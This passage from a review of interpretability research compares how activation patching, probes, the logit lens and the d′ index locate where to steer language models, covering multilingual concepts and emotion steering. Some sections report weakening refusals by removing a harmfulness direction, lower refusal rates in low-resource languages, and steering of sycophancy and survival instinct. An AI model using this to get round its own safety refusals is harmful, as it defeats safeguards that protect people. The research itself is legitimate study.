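Patches at early layers had no effect. Patches at layers 12 to 16 carried over the output language but not the concept, and patches at later layers carried over both. At the last token, the model apparently computed the output language in earlier layers than the concept to translate.

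Dumas and colleagues then patched a different position, the last token of the word to be translated, at some layer and all later ones. The model now answered "book" in Chinese, so the patch had changed the concept but not the language. This worked if the patch began at layer 15 or earlier. After that, the prompt's last token already carried the concept, so changing the original word was too late. At the prompt's last token, the concept could be changed only from about layer 16. Choosing where to intervene therefore means choosing a token position as well as a layer.

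The result still left two explanations. The model might have a concept of a book that all languages share, or it might have a separate German version that it knows how to translate into Chinese. To tell them apart, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept over prompts with five different input languages. If an activation is the sum of a concept part c and a language part ℓ, the average is

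c + (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ₅)/5

and the concept survives. If concept and language are entangled, the average should be a confusing mixture. Patching in the average made the correct Chinese translation more likely than patching in a single activation did. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages gave no such improvement, so the benefit did not come from averaging alone. The same held in several other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

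The experiments used simple, mostly concrete words, and Dumas and colleagues note that complex or culture-specific concepts might behave differently. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) has since adapted the method to track how shared concept spaces develop during training.

This kind of independence does not require dominance. For example, the rectangle has exactly the form c + ℓ, but its score under LASA's rule is negative.

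In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) added controls that separate content from general signals about the task. They took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last token's activation from the successful run into the failing one. The copied activation came from either the same sentence (a matched donor) or a different one (a shuffled donor), so only the matched donor could supply the right content.

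In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, patches from successful translations into English had almost no effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, the score for overlap with the correct English translation rose from about 8 to 28.5 out of 100 for both the matched and shuffled donors, because the output switched to English. Content followed at layer 17, where accuracy on reading questions the model had originally got wrong in one language reached 71% with the matched donor, up from 22% at layer 16. Accuracy with the shuffled donor stayed at about 26%, close to guessing among four options. The choice of a particular non-English language came around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two other models.

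Without the shuffled donor, the large improvement at layer 16 could have been mistaken for a transfer of meaning. The study also found that a sparse autoencoder clearly separated related target languages at later layers, but changing the last token's activation there did not change the output language.

The order of language and content may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite order from theirs. A layer profile measured on translation prompts might therefore not hold for other tasks.

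### Features that languages share

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), Anthropic's interpretability team reached similar conclusions by tracing individual features as Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The team identified features for the operation (finding an opposite), the word "small" and the language, then replaced each in turn.

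Inserting synonym features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in each of the three languages. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot" in the right language, and replacing early language features changed only the language. These interventions directly demonstrate control, though the synonym features had to be six times as strong as in an ordinary prompt. The model still defaulted to English, partly because the shared features had stronger direct connections to English words.

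The team also measured feature overlap between a paragraph and its translation, dividing the number of features active in both texts by the number active in either. Relative to unrelated paragraphs, the overlap was highest in the middle layers and low near the first and last layers. It was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for pairs of languages with different scripts.

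Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that this measure of overlap increases with text length, which could mean that stray activations were inflating it. To test this, they compared the first and last sentences, which are about equally long, in paired English and French paragraphs, and found that the last sentences had more features in common. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences had fewer features in common than the first, so a general build-up of stray activations cannot easily explain the increase. Jermyn and Gurnee conclude that the model forms a fuller representation as it processes more text, though they present the result as preliminary. A profile computed from single-sentence prompts may therefore understate the overlap between two languages in longer texts.

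### Subtracting each language's mean

The simplest way to separate dominance from independence is to remove the average difference between languages. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) proposed this for multilingual BERT. It treats a sentence's activation as a language part plus a meaning part, estimates the language part as the average over many sentences in that language, and subtracts it:

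h ← h − (mean activation for the sentence's language)

The reasoning is that features common to a language's sentences, such as function words, show up in the average, while the content of individual sentences largely cancels out. In the rectangle, language adds only a constant offset, so subtracting the average removes all of language's apparent dominance.

*The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 4,146 image descriptions in ten languages and English. Before subtraction, the nearest activation in another language was the correct translation about 98% of the time, and the average RSA score between languages was about 0.77. The subtraction widened the gap in cosine similarity between translations and unrelated descriptions from 0.18 to 0.66 in one model and from 0.09 to 0.69 in the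 other.

These increases come mostly from removing what all activations have in common, the narrow cone described earlier, rather than from removing language information that had been hiding the meaning. Subtracting a language's mean removes both. Once both languages have a mean of zero, the average similarity of unrelated descriptions has to be close to 0. It fell from 0.65 to 0.0006 in the first model and from 0.81 to 0.001 in the second.

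The published figures can be used to roughly separate the two effects. Suppose each activation has length 1 and is the sum of four unrelated parts: one common to all activations, one for the language, one for the meaning and a remainder. The similarity of unrelated descriptions in different languages then gives the common part, and the gap before subtraction gives the meaning part. The gap after subtraction equals meaning/(meaning + remainder), which gives the remainder. The language part is what is left after accounting for the other three.

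| Share of squared length | InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all activations | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Language | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Meaning | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Remainder | 0.09 | 0.04 |

On this estimate, meaning already accounted for more of the distance between activations than language did, and the raw gap was low mainly because of the component that all activations share. To measure how much language contributes, researchers should therefore subtract the overall mean first, then compare the results before and after also subtracting each language's mean.

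The language part can have a large effect on behaviour even if it is small. When Zheng and colleagues moved InternVL's activations at an intermediate layer towards the English mean by 0.3% of the activations' length, every Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese response switched to English. Applying the opposite shift in the upper layers restored the original language in 70% to 100% of responses, but the responses mentioned only 8% of the objects in the image, down from 52%. Subtracting a language's mean while the model runs is a strong intervention, even though it is harmless when computing a score.

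Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, argue that language is the main organising factor throughout the model and that the middle layers are not language-neutral. They compared 400,000 parliamentary sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French at each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. At the first, middle and last layers, 98% to 99% of the sentences were closest to the average activation for their own language. A classifier for about 200 languages did almost equally well at every layer, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.88 and 0.91.

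Martins and Dunn show that language is readable at every layer, which corrects the idea that middle layers discard it, but they don't show that language dominates. Suppose the rectangle's two questions were 40 units apart and its two languages only 1. Every point would still be closer to its own language's average (20 units away) than to the other's (20.02), and a classifier could identify the language perfectly. Yet the silhouette would be 0.98 with the points grouped by question and −0.49 with them grouped by language. Martins and Dunn also used a much smaller model than the seven in the LASA study, and Anthropic's comparison suggests that larger models share more between languages.

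### One layer for every language and purpose

LASA uses a single layer for all languages, but the best layer may vary between them. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) scaled parts of each layer up and down and measured how the number of safe responses changed, using 36,000 harmful queries in 18 languages. Some layers mattered in most languages, while others mattered only in particular ones. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that languages share safety features most in the middle layers, but safety signals are strongest in other layers. A score for how well languages align would not show this difference.

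The best layer also depends on what the intervention should change. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) steered Gemma-3-12B towards features of the prompt's own language and tried every layer on a reasoning test. The two largest gains were away from the middle layers, with 13.9 percentage points at layer 6 and 13.4 at layer 47, the last. Evidence on steering meaning across languages is mixed. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) cites one study that found a refusal direction that works in many languages and another in which how well steering worked depended on the language.

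*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) provides a partial check on LASA's layers because it uses two of the same models. Aziz, Hanif and Koto computed a difference-of-means direction for harmfulness from ten widely used languages and removed it at one layer at a time. Refusals fell most at layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 15 in Qwen2.5-7B, in each case four layers before the one the silhouette rule had chosen (14 and 19). This fits the expectation that a good intervention site lies before a good reading site, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

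Aziz and colleagues also show that a concept can be readable in a model without reliably determining its behaviour. Across three models, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in widely used languages to 43.9% in those with the least training data. The harmfulness direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in these low-data languages, with an AUC above 0.85 in most cases. However, harmful requests scored lower along the direction than in widely used languages, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses. Adding more of the direction restored many but not all refusals.

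## Probing accuracy compared with steering results

The mismatch between readability and behaviour that Aziz and colleagues found across languages can also occur across layers. Many researchers train a probe at every layer, find where it is most accurate, and steer there. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, describe a common version in which the probe's weights also serve as the steering vector. They caution that a more accurate probe does not necessarily give a more reliable vector. Testing the practice requires measuring both probing accuracy and steering effect across the layers of one model. The studies that have done this found anything from no relationship between the two to a fairly strong one.

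### Emotion steering in three models

Wang, Dang and colleagues ran the most direct test, on the three multimodal models in their emotion study. They whitened the activations, trained probes to recognise emotions in audio or images, and tested the probes on text. The probing curve measures how well the model's representation of emotion carries over between kinds of input, and a probe trained only on text might peak at a different layer. For steering, they subtracted the average activation for neutral inputs from the average for an emotion, removed the layer's two leading principal components, and scaled the result to 12% of the activation's length. A separate classifier estimated how joyful the responses were.

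In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the probe was most accurate at layer 27, the last of 28 layers numbered from 0. The table shows how steering changed the probability of joy, averaged over 30 prompts.

| Layers steered | Change in joy | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | +0.02 | −0.08 to +0.13 | +0.02 |
| 18 | +0.15 | −0.004 to +0.31 | −0.07 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.55 | +0.39 to +0.69 | −0.10 |

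Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold gap in effect between steering four layers (0.549) and steering layer 27 alone (0.021). They attribute the gap mainly to position, but each of the four layers received a full-strength push. Moving a single push from layer 27 to layer 18 raised the effect by 0.13, and steering three more layers raised it by another 0.40, so about three quarters of the difference came with the extra layers. The ratio is also unstable because 0.021 is indistinguishable from zero. Even the sevenfold gap between layer 18 alone and layer 27 alone is uncertain in this test, since the interval for layer 18 includes zero and overlaps with the one for layer 27.

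A sweep of all 28 layers, with 20 prompts and five random seeds at each layer, gives better evidence. The effect on joy peaked at layer 18 (+0.19) and was near zero at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. Anger peaked at layer 17 (+0.08) and sadness at layer 20 (+0.04). In GPT-5.5's ratings of responses from the four-layer version, joy clearly increased (+0.25), but anger and sadness barely did (+0.02 each), so the curves for those two emotions are weak evidence. For joy, the last layer is a bad place to steer this model, even though the probe is most accurate there.

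Wang and colleagues decided in advance to count probing and steering as dissociated if the correlation between their curves was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. The steering peaks below are averages over the three emotions.

| Model | Layers | Probe peak | Steering peak | Correlation of the curves | Change in joy, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 | +0.55 |
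| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 | +0.42 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 | +0.02 |

All three models failed the correlation criterion and met the distance criterion. The distance criterion is easy to meet, because two peaks placed at random in models of these sizes would be at least five layers apart 70% to 77% of the time. The result rules out close agreement between the peaks, but the correlations are positive, so probing accuracy still gives some information about where steering works.

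In MiniCPM, probe accuracy peaks before steering does, the reverse of the order in the other two models. But steering four layers of MiniCPM had no detectable effect on joy, so the location of its steering peak may be mostly noise. Wang and colleagues recommend steering between about 50% and 75% of the way through the network because all three steering peaks fall in or near that range. The uncertainty about MiniCPM's peak also weakens this recommendation, and three layers picked at random would lie as close together as these peaks about 17% of the time.

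In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found no universal band of layers for steering the output language in seven models. In the 24-layer Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23, while steering from English to Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21.

### Accuracy on a plateau

The probing curve often has no clear peak. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) probed three language models at a range of depths and found that accuracy varied little from three eighths of the depth upward. In the Qwen model, the best layer had an AUC of 0.960 averaged over three tasks, and the layer the study used had 0.957. In the Gemma model, the figures were 0.962 and 0.960.

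When probes are about equally accurate across a plateau of layers, chance can easily decide which layer ranks first. Suppose the probes at two layers disagree on ten of 375 yes-or-no test inputs, and the first probe is right on six of them. The first layer then ranks higher by about 0.5 percentage points, but this is no stronger evidence of a real difference than six heads in ten tosses is of a biased coin. If steering works at only a quarter of the layers on the plateau, picking the one with the most accurate probe may do little better than picking at random, which would succeed one time in four.

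The plateau also explains part of the gap in Qwen2.5-Omni. The probe there reached 95% of its maximum accuracy at layer 20, where steering peaked, and then rose slowly until layer 27. Choosing the earliest layer within 5% of the maximum would therefore have identified the best steering layer. But this rule fails in MiniCPM, where it would pick layer 10 or earlier, at least nine layers before the steering peak.

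*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports an extreme case of saturation. Billa gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with single-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of", and steered the model towards one target answer for each of five kinds of prompt. A linear probe was more than 93% accurate at all 26 layers, but steering at early layers did not change the probability of the target answer.

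The 93% figure may exaggerate how readable the answers were. Only 10 of the 433 prompts that asked the model to continue a sequence had the target answer, "November". If the probe's task was to separate these ten from the rest, always guessing "not November" would have been 97.7% accurate. The same strategy would have scored 90% on the geography prompts. Balanced accuracy, or a baseline that always guesses the larger class, would show whether the early layers contained the answers.

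Probe accuracy can be more useful when it varies between layers. Billa also steered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct away from refusing harmful requests. Accuracy along the refusal direction rose from 65% at layer 0 to almost 99% at the middle layer, and its rank correlation with the steering effect was 0.95 over the eight layers tested. Both increased with depth, so the correlation does not show that accuracy helps choose a layer any better than depth alone. One way to avoid the ceiling on accuracy is to measure how far apart the groups are instead, as Hundia and colleagues do with the discriminability index.

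### Mixed results for speech recognition

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, compared probing and steering in speech recognition, where some groups of speakers get more transcription errors than others. They tried to reduce these errors by shifting one group's activations towards those of a group with fewer errors. If probing accuracy is a good guide to where to intervene, steering should remove the most errors at the layers where the probe best recognised the speaker's group.

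In Whisper, a speech recogniser trained by OpenAI, probe accuracy for speakers' sex or gender did not correlate significantly with steering benefit. The rank correlation was 0.004 when the steering vector was a difference of means and −0.29 when it was the probe's weights. With the difference-of-means vector, the probe was most accurate at layer 9, but steering worked best at layer 23. For speakers' age in HuBERT, another recogniser, the correlation was 0.64, and the two peaks were one layer apart, at layers 13 and 12. On a second set of recordings, the correlation for age was 0.51, this time with the probe's weights as the vector.

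The contrast may depend more on how much steering could improve than on the probes. HuBERT's error rates for teenagers and people in their forties differed by 9.87 percentage points. Whisper's rates for male and female speakers differed by only 0.76 points, which left little benefit to measure at any layer. When the benefits are tiny, differences between layers are mostly noise, and even a perfect diagnostic would correlate poorly with them.

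All the improvements were small. Bourrel and colleagues reran 22 settings, mostly promising ones from earlier searches, and none reduced the error rate by as much as 0.7 points. In nine of them, the 95% interval included only improvements, but selecting settings after a search makes such intervals look better than they should. The study is good evidence that a readable attribute need not be a useful target for steering. It is weaker evidence about which layer to choose, because steering barely worked anywhere.

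### Alignment with the output

Billa proposes replacing the trained probe with the logit lens and counting how often the correct answer is the top token at each layer. Unlike a probe, this readout has no weights to train, so it cannot be fitted to a direction that just happens to separate the labels.

The argument for it is that the residual stream carries a steering vector v forward to the output layer unless a later layer removes it. Let uₜ be the output layer's vector for token t, so that the model's score for t is the dot product of uₜ with the final activation. Ignoring the normalisation before the output layer, steering with strength α changes the score by

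Δzₜ = α(uₜ · v) + uₜ · r

where r is the total change in what the later layers write into the stream because of the steering. The first term needs no further computation. It is large if v already points towards the target token, which Billa calls output alignment. High logit-lens accuracy means that activations with different answers already differ along the output vectors, so the difference between their means is likely to be aligned too. A trained probe can be just as accurate along a direction that the output layer ignores.

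A good logit-lens score does not guarantee that the steering vector is aligned. For prompts about odd and even numbers, the lens was correct up to 27% of the time, but steering raised the probability of the target answer by less than one percentage point. The word "odd" ranked below 13,000th among the tokens the steering vector promoted.

In Gemma-2-2B, logit-lens accuracy was zero at layers 0 to 15 for all five kinds of prompt and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Across layers, its rank correlation with the steering effect ranged from 0.63 to 0.92, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Because accuracy and the steering effect both rise with depth, Billa controlled for the layer number. The correlation in Gemma was then 0.51 over all five kinds of prompt. For geography alone, it was 0.37 and no longer significant.

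This control probably removes only part of the influence of depth, because it subtracts a straight-line trend, while both curves stay flat for most of the network and then rise steeply. Two quantities that are 0 up to layer 17 and 1 afterwards would still correlate perfectly after the same correction, even if they were otherwise unrelated. A fixed late layer is therefore a fairer comparison. The next table shows the effect of steering at each method's chosen layer, as a share of the effect at the best layer in a full sweep.

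| Prompts | Highest logit-lens accuracy, final layer excluded | Always the second-to-last layer | Highest probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | 92% | 87% |
| Geography | 100% | 79% | 40% |
| Word changes | 99.6% | 99.6% | not tested |
| Analogies | 100% | 100% | not tested |

Always steering at the second-to-last layer works nearly as well as choosing the layer with the logit lens, which does better only for arithmetic and geography. Billa stresses that the lens beats the middle layer, but steering there had almost no effect on these prompts. These results support output alignment as an explanation of late steering more than they support computing it at every layer. Choosing the layer with the trained probe did worse than always using the second-to-last layer in all three cases where Billa tested it.

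Excluding the final layer matters a great deal for geography. If it is included, logit-lens accuracy peaks there, at 28%, but steering at that layer has only 0.1% of the effect it has at layer 22, the best layer. The 28% figure is suspicious in any case, because applying the output layer to the final activation should reproduce the model's own answers, which were right 60% of the time. Billa attributes such anomalies in other models to a mismatch in normalisation but suspects a different cause in Gemma.

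The method is also limited to behaviours that consist of a single token, because it uses the lens to check for one definite answer. Honesty, refusal and a change of tone can take many forms and depend on several tokens. Billa suggests extending the method to the first token of a longer answer or to a set of tokens, but has not tested this systematically. Some steering vectors were also based on very few examples, with three prompts for the target answer in the analogy group and four in the word-change group.

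### Steering before the answer appears

Steering can also be effective at layers before the logit lens detects the target concept. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering was most effective around layers 18 to 20, but the word for the target emotion typically entered the lens's top 50 tokens only at layer 23, so choosing the layer with the lens would have meant steering too late.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found a larger gap with function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Nadaf computed each vector by averaging the activations for prompts with correct examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and subtracting the average for prompts without examples. The experiments covered 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the task was to put verbs into the past tense, steering an instruction-tuned Llama model worked best around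 layer 14 on average, but the logit lens first detected correct answers at layer 24.

Steering succeeded where the lens failed in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, and the reverse happened in three. For example, steering the base Llama model at layer 4 made it name a country's capital correctly 88% of the time, although in unsteered runs the correct token was among the lens's top ten for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer.

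Different scoring rules account for some of this gap. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, whereas the lens was scored only on whether the first token was correct. An answer that began with "the city of" could therefore count as a success for steering but a failure for the lens. The scoring difference does not explain the past-tense result, where both methods succeeded but at layers about ten apart.

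Billa's steering vectors encode an answer, such as "November", and work near the end of the network, where they can raise that token's score directly. Nadaf's encode an operation, such as "form the past tense", and must be added before the layers that perform it. When Nadaf applied the output layer to these vectors, the top tokens were mostly meaningless fragments, even for vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy. The effect of Nadaf's vectors therefore comes mainly from the second term in the equation above.

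Both results can arise in a simplified network. Suppose the output layer chooses between "Paris" and "London" using only the first coordinate of the activation. At layer 5, the second coordinate records the city, but the first does not. Layer 12 copies the city into the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe can read the city | Yes | Yes |
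| Logit lens can read the city | No | Yes |
| Steering the second coordinate changes the answer | Yes | No |
| Steering the first coordinate changes the answer | Yes | Yes |

Steering the second coordinate works very well at layer 5 and fails at layer 15, although a probe can read the city from it equally well at both layers. If layer 12 took the city from another token instead, steering the second coordinate would fail at layer 5 too. Early steering in Billa's experiments may have failed for a similar reason.

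### Effects that fade downstream

At layer 15 of this network, the choice of direction matters as much as the choice of layer. Both coordinates now record the city, so a probe can use either. If the two groups have the same covariance Σ and are normally distributed, the most accurate linear probe has weights

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋)

where m₊ and m₋ are the average activations of the groups. Suppose the averages differ by 4 in the first coordinate and by 1 in the second, the standard deviations are 4 and 0.2, and the coordinates vary independently. The probe then gives the second coordinate 100 times as much weight as the first, because it is much less noisy. The difference-of-means vector, (4, 1), points mostly along the first. Steering with the probe's weights would have almost no effect on the answer, while steering with the difference of means would change it.

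Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, found a similar contrast in a real model. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes could predict these ratings from activations, and the researchers chose to steer at layer 9 because the probes were close to their best there. Adding the probe's weights at a single layer did not change the ratings. Probes at later layers could detect the added emotion, but only for a few layers. When the researchers steered layers 7 to 14 together, the effect lasted to the output. A difference-of-means vector changed the ratings even when added at a single layer.

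Bigelow and colleagues conclude that later layers correct the single-layer intervention. Steering several layers would counter such a correction by adding the vector again at each layer, but it also adds more in total, as it did in the emotion experiments. Comparing one large addition at a single layer with smaller additions across several layers, keeping the total size the same, would separate the effect of repeating the intervention from the effect of its total size.

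It would also help to measure how much of the original vector survives. If h′ and h are the activations at a later layer with and without steering, the surviving share is

(h′ − h) · v / (α‖v‖²)

A share near 0 means later layers have cancelled the vector. If the share stays near 1 but behaviour does not change, the vector is still present but later layers make little use of it. A probe at a later layer cannot reliably distinguish these cases, because it may detect the emotion along another direction.

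The effect of steering faded even more clearly in another speech experiment. Bourrel and colleagues added a probe's direction at layer 4 of Wav2Vec2, a third speech recogniser, so that probes would classify recordings of male speakers as female. The share that the next layer's probe classified as female rose from 8% to 99.87%, but by the last layer it was 40.6%, compared with 39.7% without steering. The error rate rose from 36.76% to 36.88%.

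An intervention's effect can also persist without improving the model's output much. In Whisper, a similar intervention raised the share classified as female from 5% to 97% at the last layer of the encoder, which processes the audio, but lowered the error rate by only 0.24 percentage points. The decoder, which writes the transcript, may depend little on the information that the probe reads. *Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of how gains and losses affect a language model's risk-taking, found a direction at layer 18 of a Gemma model that indicated whether an outcome had been realised, but steering along it did not reliably change the model's choices. The study steered at only one layer, so it doesn't show whether the direction would have worked at another.

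Gao and colleagues add a practical reason to distrust a probe's direction. Averaged over six models and six data sets, their probe and a more complex method had almost identical accuracy across layers (81.85% and 81.88%). But when they repeatedly dropped a fifth of the training data, their probe's direction changed less than the other method's. Difference-of-means vectors were even more stable on average but classified the inputs less accurately. Accuracy therefore does not determine which vector a researcher will add to the model.

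### Too few layers left

Wang and colleagues combine readability with the number of layers left to act in a two-factor formula:

steering effect ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)

The first factor requires the layer to contain enough information about the emotion, and the second requires enough later layers to act on the change. With θ and τ fitted separately for each model, the formula predicted the steering peak exactly in Qwen2.5-Omni and missed it by one layer in Phi-4. In MiniCPM, it predicted layer 10, but the peak was at layer 19. The successes are weak evidence because the formula has two free parameters fitted to locate one peak, but it shows how steering can become less effective while probing accuracy is still rising.

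The number of layers left matters less if the vector points directly at an output token, which is why Billa could steer near the end, and more if later layers have to turn a general change, such as a more joyful tone, into particular words. Token position also matters. *Line of Sight* (2025) steered a model that answers questions about images by changing the activations at the image tokens, and the effect weakened with depth. Setting those activations to zero after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the responses. Apparently the model had already moved the relevant information to other positions, so a probe that still detected the object at the image tokens would be reading information the model no longer used.

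Srivastav tested 20 combinations of model, language pair and direction, and in every one, sufficiently strong steering at late layers damaged the text. The damage, often repetition, typically began about three quarters of the way through the network. A researcher who counted only Chinese characters could mistake these layers for the best ones to steer, because steering there does make the model produce Chinese, even if it repeats itself.

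A probe that separates English from Chinese has the same accuracy whichever way the researcher wants to steer, so even a better probe's accuracy cannot predict which direction will work better. Srivastav's results show that the difference can be large. In Qwen 3.5-9B, steering from Chinese to English succeeded without heavy repetition in 82.5% of outputs across all layers and strengths, compared with 6.6% in the opposite direction. The useful layers can differ too. In the 2-billion-parameter model, steering towards English worked across much of the network, while steering towards Chinese worked mainly in the later layers.

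## Class separation compared with steering results

The discriminability index d′ measures how far apart two groups are, so unlike probing accuracy, it can keep rising after a classifier gets everything right. Results with d′ are the best evidence so far that geometry can help choose where to steer, but most of them lack a depth baseline, and a closely related score did no better than random choice.

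### What d′ measures

The index starts from the difference-of-means vector v. Let m be the midpoint between the two group means. Hundia and colleagues give each activation a a position on the line through the means:

κ(a) = 2 · (a − m) · v / ‖v‖²

The mean of the examples without the behaviour lies at −1 on this scale, and the mean of those with it lies at +1. The index is the gap between the means divided by the typical spread:

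d′ = |mean(κ₊) − mean(κ₋)| / √(½(var(κ₊) + var(κ₋)))

The gap is always 2, so a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group gives d′ = 4.

If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the best cutoff is halfway between the means. Its accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| d′ | Accuracy | Expected errors in 600 activations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.1% | 95 |
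| 4 | 97.7% | 14 |
| 6 | 99.87% | 0.8 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 0.02 |

With 300 examples in each group, a classifier would score about 100% whether a layer's d′ is 6 or 8. The two d′ values are still easy to tell apart, because each has a sampling error of only about 0.2.

Class separation is also directly linked to steering, because adding v once moves an activation by exactly the distance between the group means, which is d′ standard deviations. When d′ is high, this moves a typical negative example out of its own group and into the middle of the other. The groups already overlap when d′ is low, and the step is small compared with the ordinary variation between inputs.

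One flaw is that researchers usually compute d′ from the same activations that they used to build v. Even random labels then give a positive score, of about

d′ ≈ √(2 · D_eff / n)

for n examples per group and an effective dimension of D_eff. With 300 examples per group, this is 0.4 when the effective dimension is 20 and 1.2 when it is 200. The bias matters little at a d′ of 8 but could reorder layers at a d′ of 2. Building v from half of the examples and measuring d′ on the other half removes it.

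### Why one direction can work better than all distances

A silhouette score uses every coordinate, whereas d′ measures separation only along the direction the researcher plans to add. In the rectangle of two questions in two languages, suppose the activations scatter around each corner with a standard deviation of 0.5. The questions are 3 apart, so d′ for the question is 3/0.5 = 6. If the distance between the languages grows from 1 to 40, d′ stays at 6, but the silhouette by question falls from about 0.65 to nearly 0.

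A typical clustering test uses examples such as translated questions, which show how a layer organises meaning in general. A researcher who wants to make a model less sycophantic instead computes d′ from sycophantic and honest answers.

d′ is therefore only as reliable as the contrast between the examples. If every bread question were in English and every bicycle question in Swahili, the difference of means would be (3, 4), which has length 5, and d′ would rise from 6 to 10. The layer would look like a better place to intervene, but the vector would change the language more than the topic.

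d′ also cannot establish control, because networks P and Q from the first section have the same activations and therefore the same d′. Like probing accuracy, d′ is the same whichever way the researcher wants to steer.

### From behaviours to layers

Researchers first used d′ to predict which behaviours can be steered at all. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 on 36 multiple-choice data sets, each about a different behaviour. On average, steering moved the model towards the desired answer, but on about a third of the test questions it moved the model away from that answer. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across data sets.

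Steering was stronger and more reliable for data sets with a high d′. It was also better where the differences between paired activations, one with the behaviour and one without, pointed in similar directions. These two properties were correlated. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, concludes that steering becomes unreliable when no single direction represents the behaviour well.

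At layer 13, a behaviour with a d′ of 6 is easier to steer than one with a d′ of 2, but this does not imply that the layer with the highest d′ for a given behaviour is the best place to steer it.

### Fifteen runs instead of 110

Hundia and colleagues tested this further step on five behaviours in three models: Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. For each behaviour, they computed d′ at layers 10 to 31 from 300 training pairs. They compared three ways of choosing a layer: testing every layer (110 runs), testing only the layer with the highest d′ (five runs), and testing the three layers with the highest d′ (15 runs). They tried five steering strengths at each layer tested. They used a validation set to choose the layer and strength, and measured final accuracy on a separate test set.

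Steering at the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. Using the best of the three layers with the highest d′ raised the median to 97%. Results for the single top layer varied widely between behaviours.

| Behaviour | Highest d′ | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring immediate rewards | 7.6–10.0 | 100% | 56% | 97% |
| Accepting correction | 5.0–6.0 | 83% | 100% | 79% |
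| Hallucination | 5.0–6.0 | 63% | 27% | 53% |
| Survival instinct | 1.7–1.9 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Sycophancy | 2.0–2.5 | 92% | Worse than no steering | 100% |

The layer ranking's weakness is clearest for hallucination. In Llama, steering at the top-ranked layer raised the share of hallucinated answers from 36% to 48%, but steering at the best layer raised it to 80%. The groups were well separated, with a high d′. For survival instinct, the groups overlapped considerably, yet steering at the top-ranked layer achieved the full improvement in two of the three models. A high d′ therefore does not guarantee that the layer ranking is right.

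The failure on sycophancy in Llama is less serious than it looks, because accuracy fell only from 86% to 82%, or two answers out of 50, and the best layer reached only 88%. With a test set of this size, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so many of the percentages in the table are uncertain.

*Predictable Steering*, an earlier version of the study by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, made the stronger claim that d′ reliably identified the optimal layer in Gemma. In the later results for Gemma, the layer with the highest d′ matched the best layer's accuracy for only one of the five behaviours, although it came within 8 percentage points for three others.

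### The missing depth baseline

Neither version compares d′ with a fixed depth or with randomly chosen layers. Any rule that selects one layer cuts the search from 110 runs to five, so this reduction is not evidence for d′ in particular.

The sweep also made the task easier by leaving out layers 0 to 9, where steering rarely works. In Llama and Qwen, the best layer was between 11 and 18 for everything except sycophancy in Llama, where it was layer 20. Always steering at layer 15 would have come within four layers of the best in nine of these ten cases. For immediate rewards in Gemma, d′ was highest at layer 21, halfway through the model's 42 layers.

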